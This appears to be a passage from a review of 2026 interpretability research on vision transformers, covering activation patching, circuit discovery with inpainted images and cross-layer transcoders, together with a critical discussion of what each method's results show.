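*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) adds information instead of removing it. The method starts with a blank image and copies in the tokens of a small block of patches, usually 3 by 3, from a real photograph. It keeps these tokens in place from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through the network, then records the score for the photograph's class. Repeating this for blocks across the photograph gives a heatmap.

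On ImageNet, these maps outperformed ten other methods in a combined masking test for three of four large vision transformers. For ViT-L/16, they scored 30.8 and the next best method scored 22.8. Copying a single token worked worst, and extending the copying into the last layers made the maps less reliable. The results suggest that a few neighbouring patch tokens can supply usable class evidence on their own. They don't show at which layer the network uses this evidence, because the class token can attend to the copied tokens at every layer in the range. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of real and blank tokens is unnatural.

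In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied connections between attention heads and MLPs instead of tokens. For each class, they took photographs the network classified correctly and used an image generator to paint over the object in copies of them. They then replaced each connection's value in turn with its value from the painted-over copy, and kept the replacement if it hardly affected the class's score. In a ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy.

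That accuracy counts only images of the chosen class, so a set of connections that favoured "zebra" on every image would also score well. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting that the combined connections for two classes can tell those classes apart. Separate searches for the same class found somewhat different sets, with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as real redundancy. If they are right, a connection can be missing from one set and still be useful in the full network.

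One result seems to conflict with the late role of the class token. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained a stand-in for CLIP's MLPs that rebuilds each layer's output from features of that layer and all earlier ones. For the class token, the stand-in used features from many earlier layers. Keeping only the four most important contributions from the 12 layers recovered the original accuracy, and removing the most important one lowered it substantially.

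But the stand-in handles each token separately and learns only to reproduce the MLP's output. If an early class token contains readable class information, the stand-in can use it to predict that output, even if CLIP gets the same information from the patch tokens later. Removing an early layer's contribution then shows what the stand-in depends on, which may differ from what CLIP uses.
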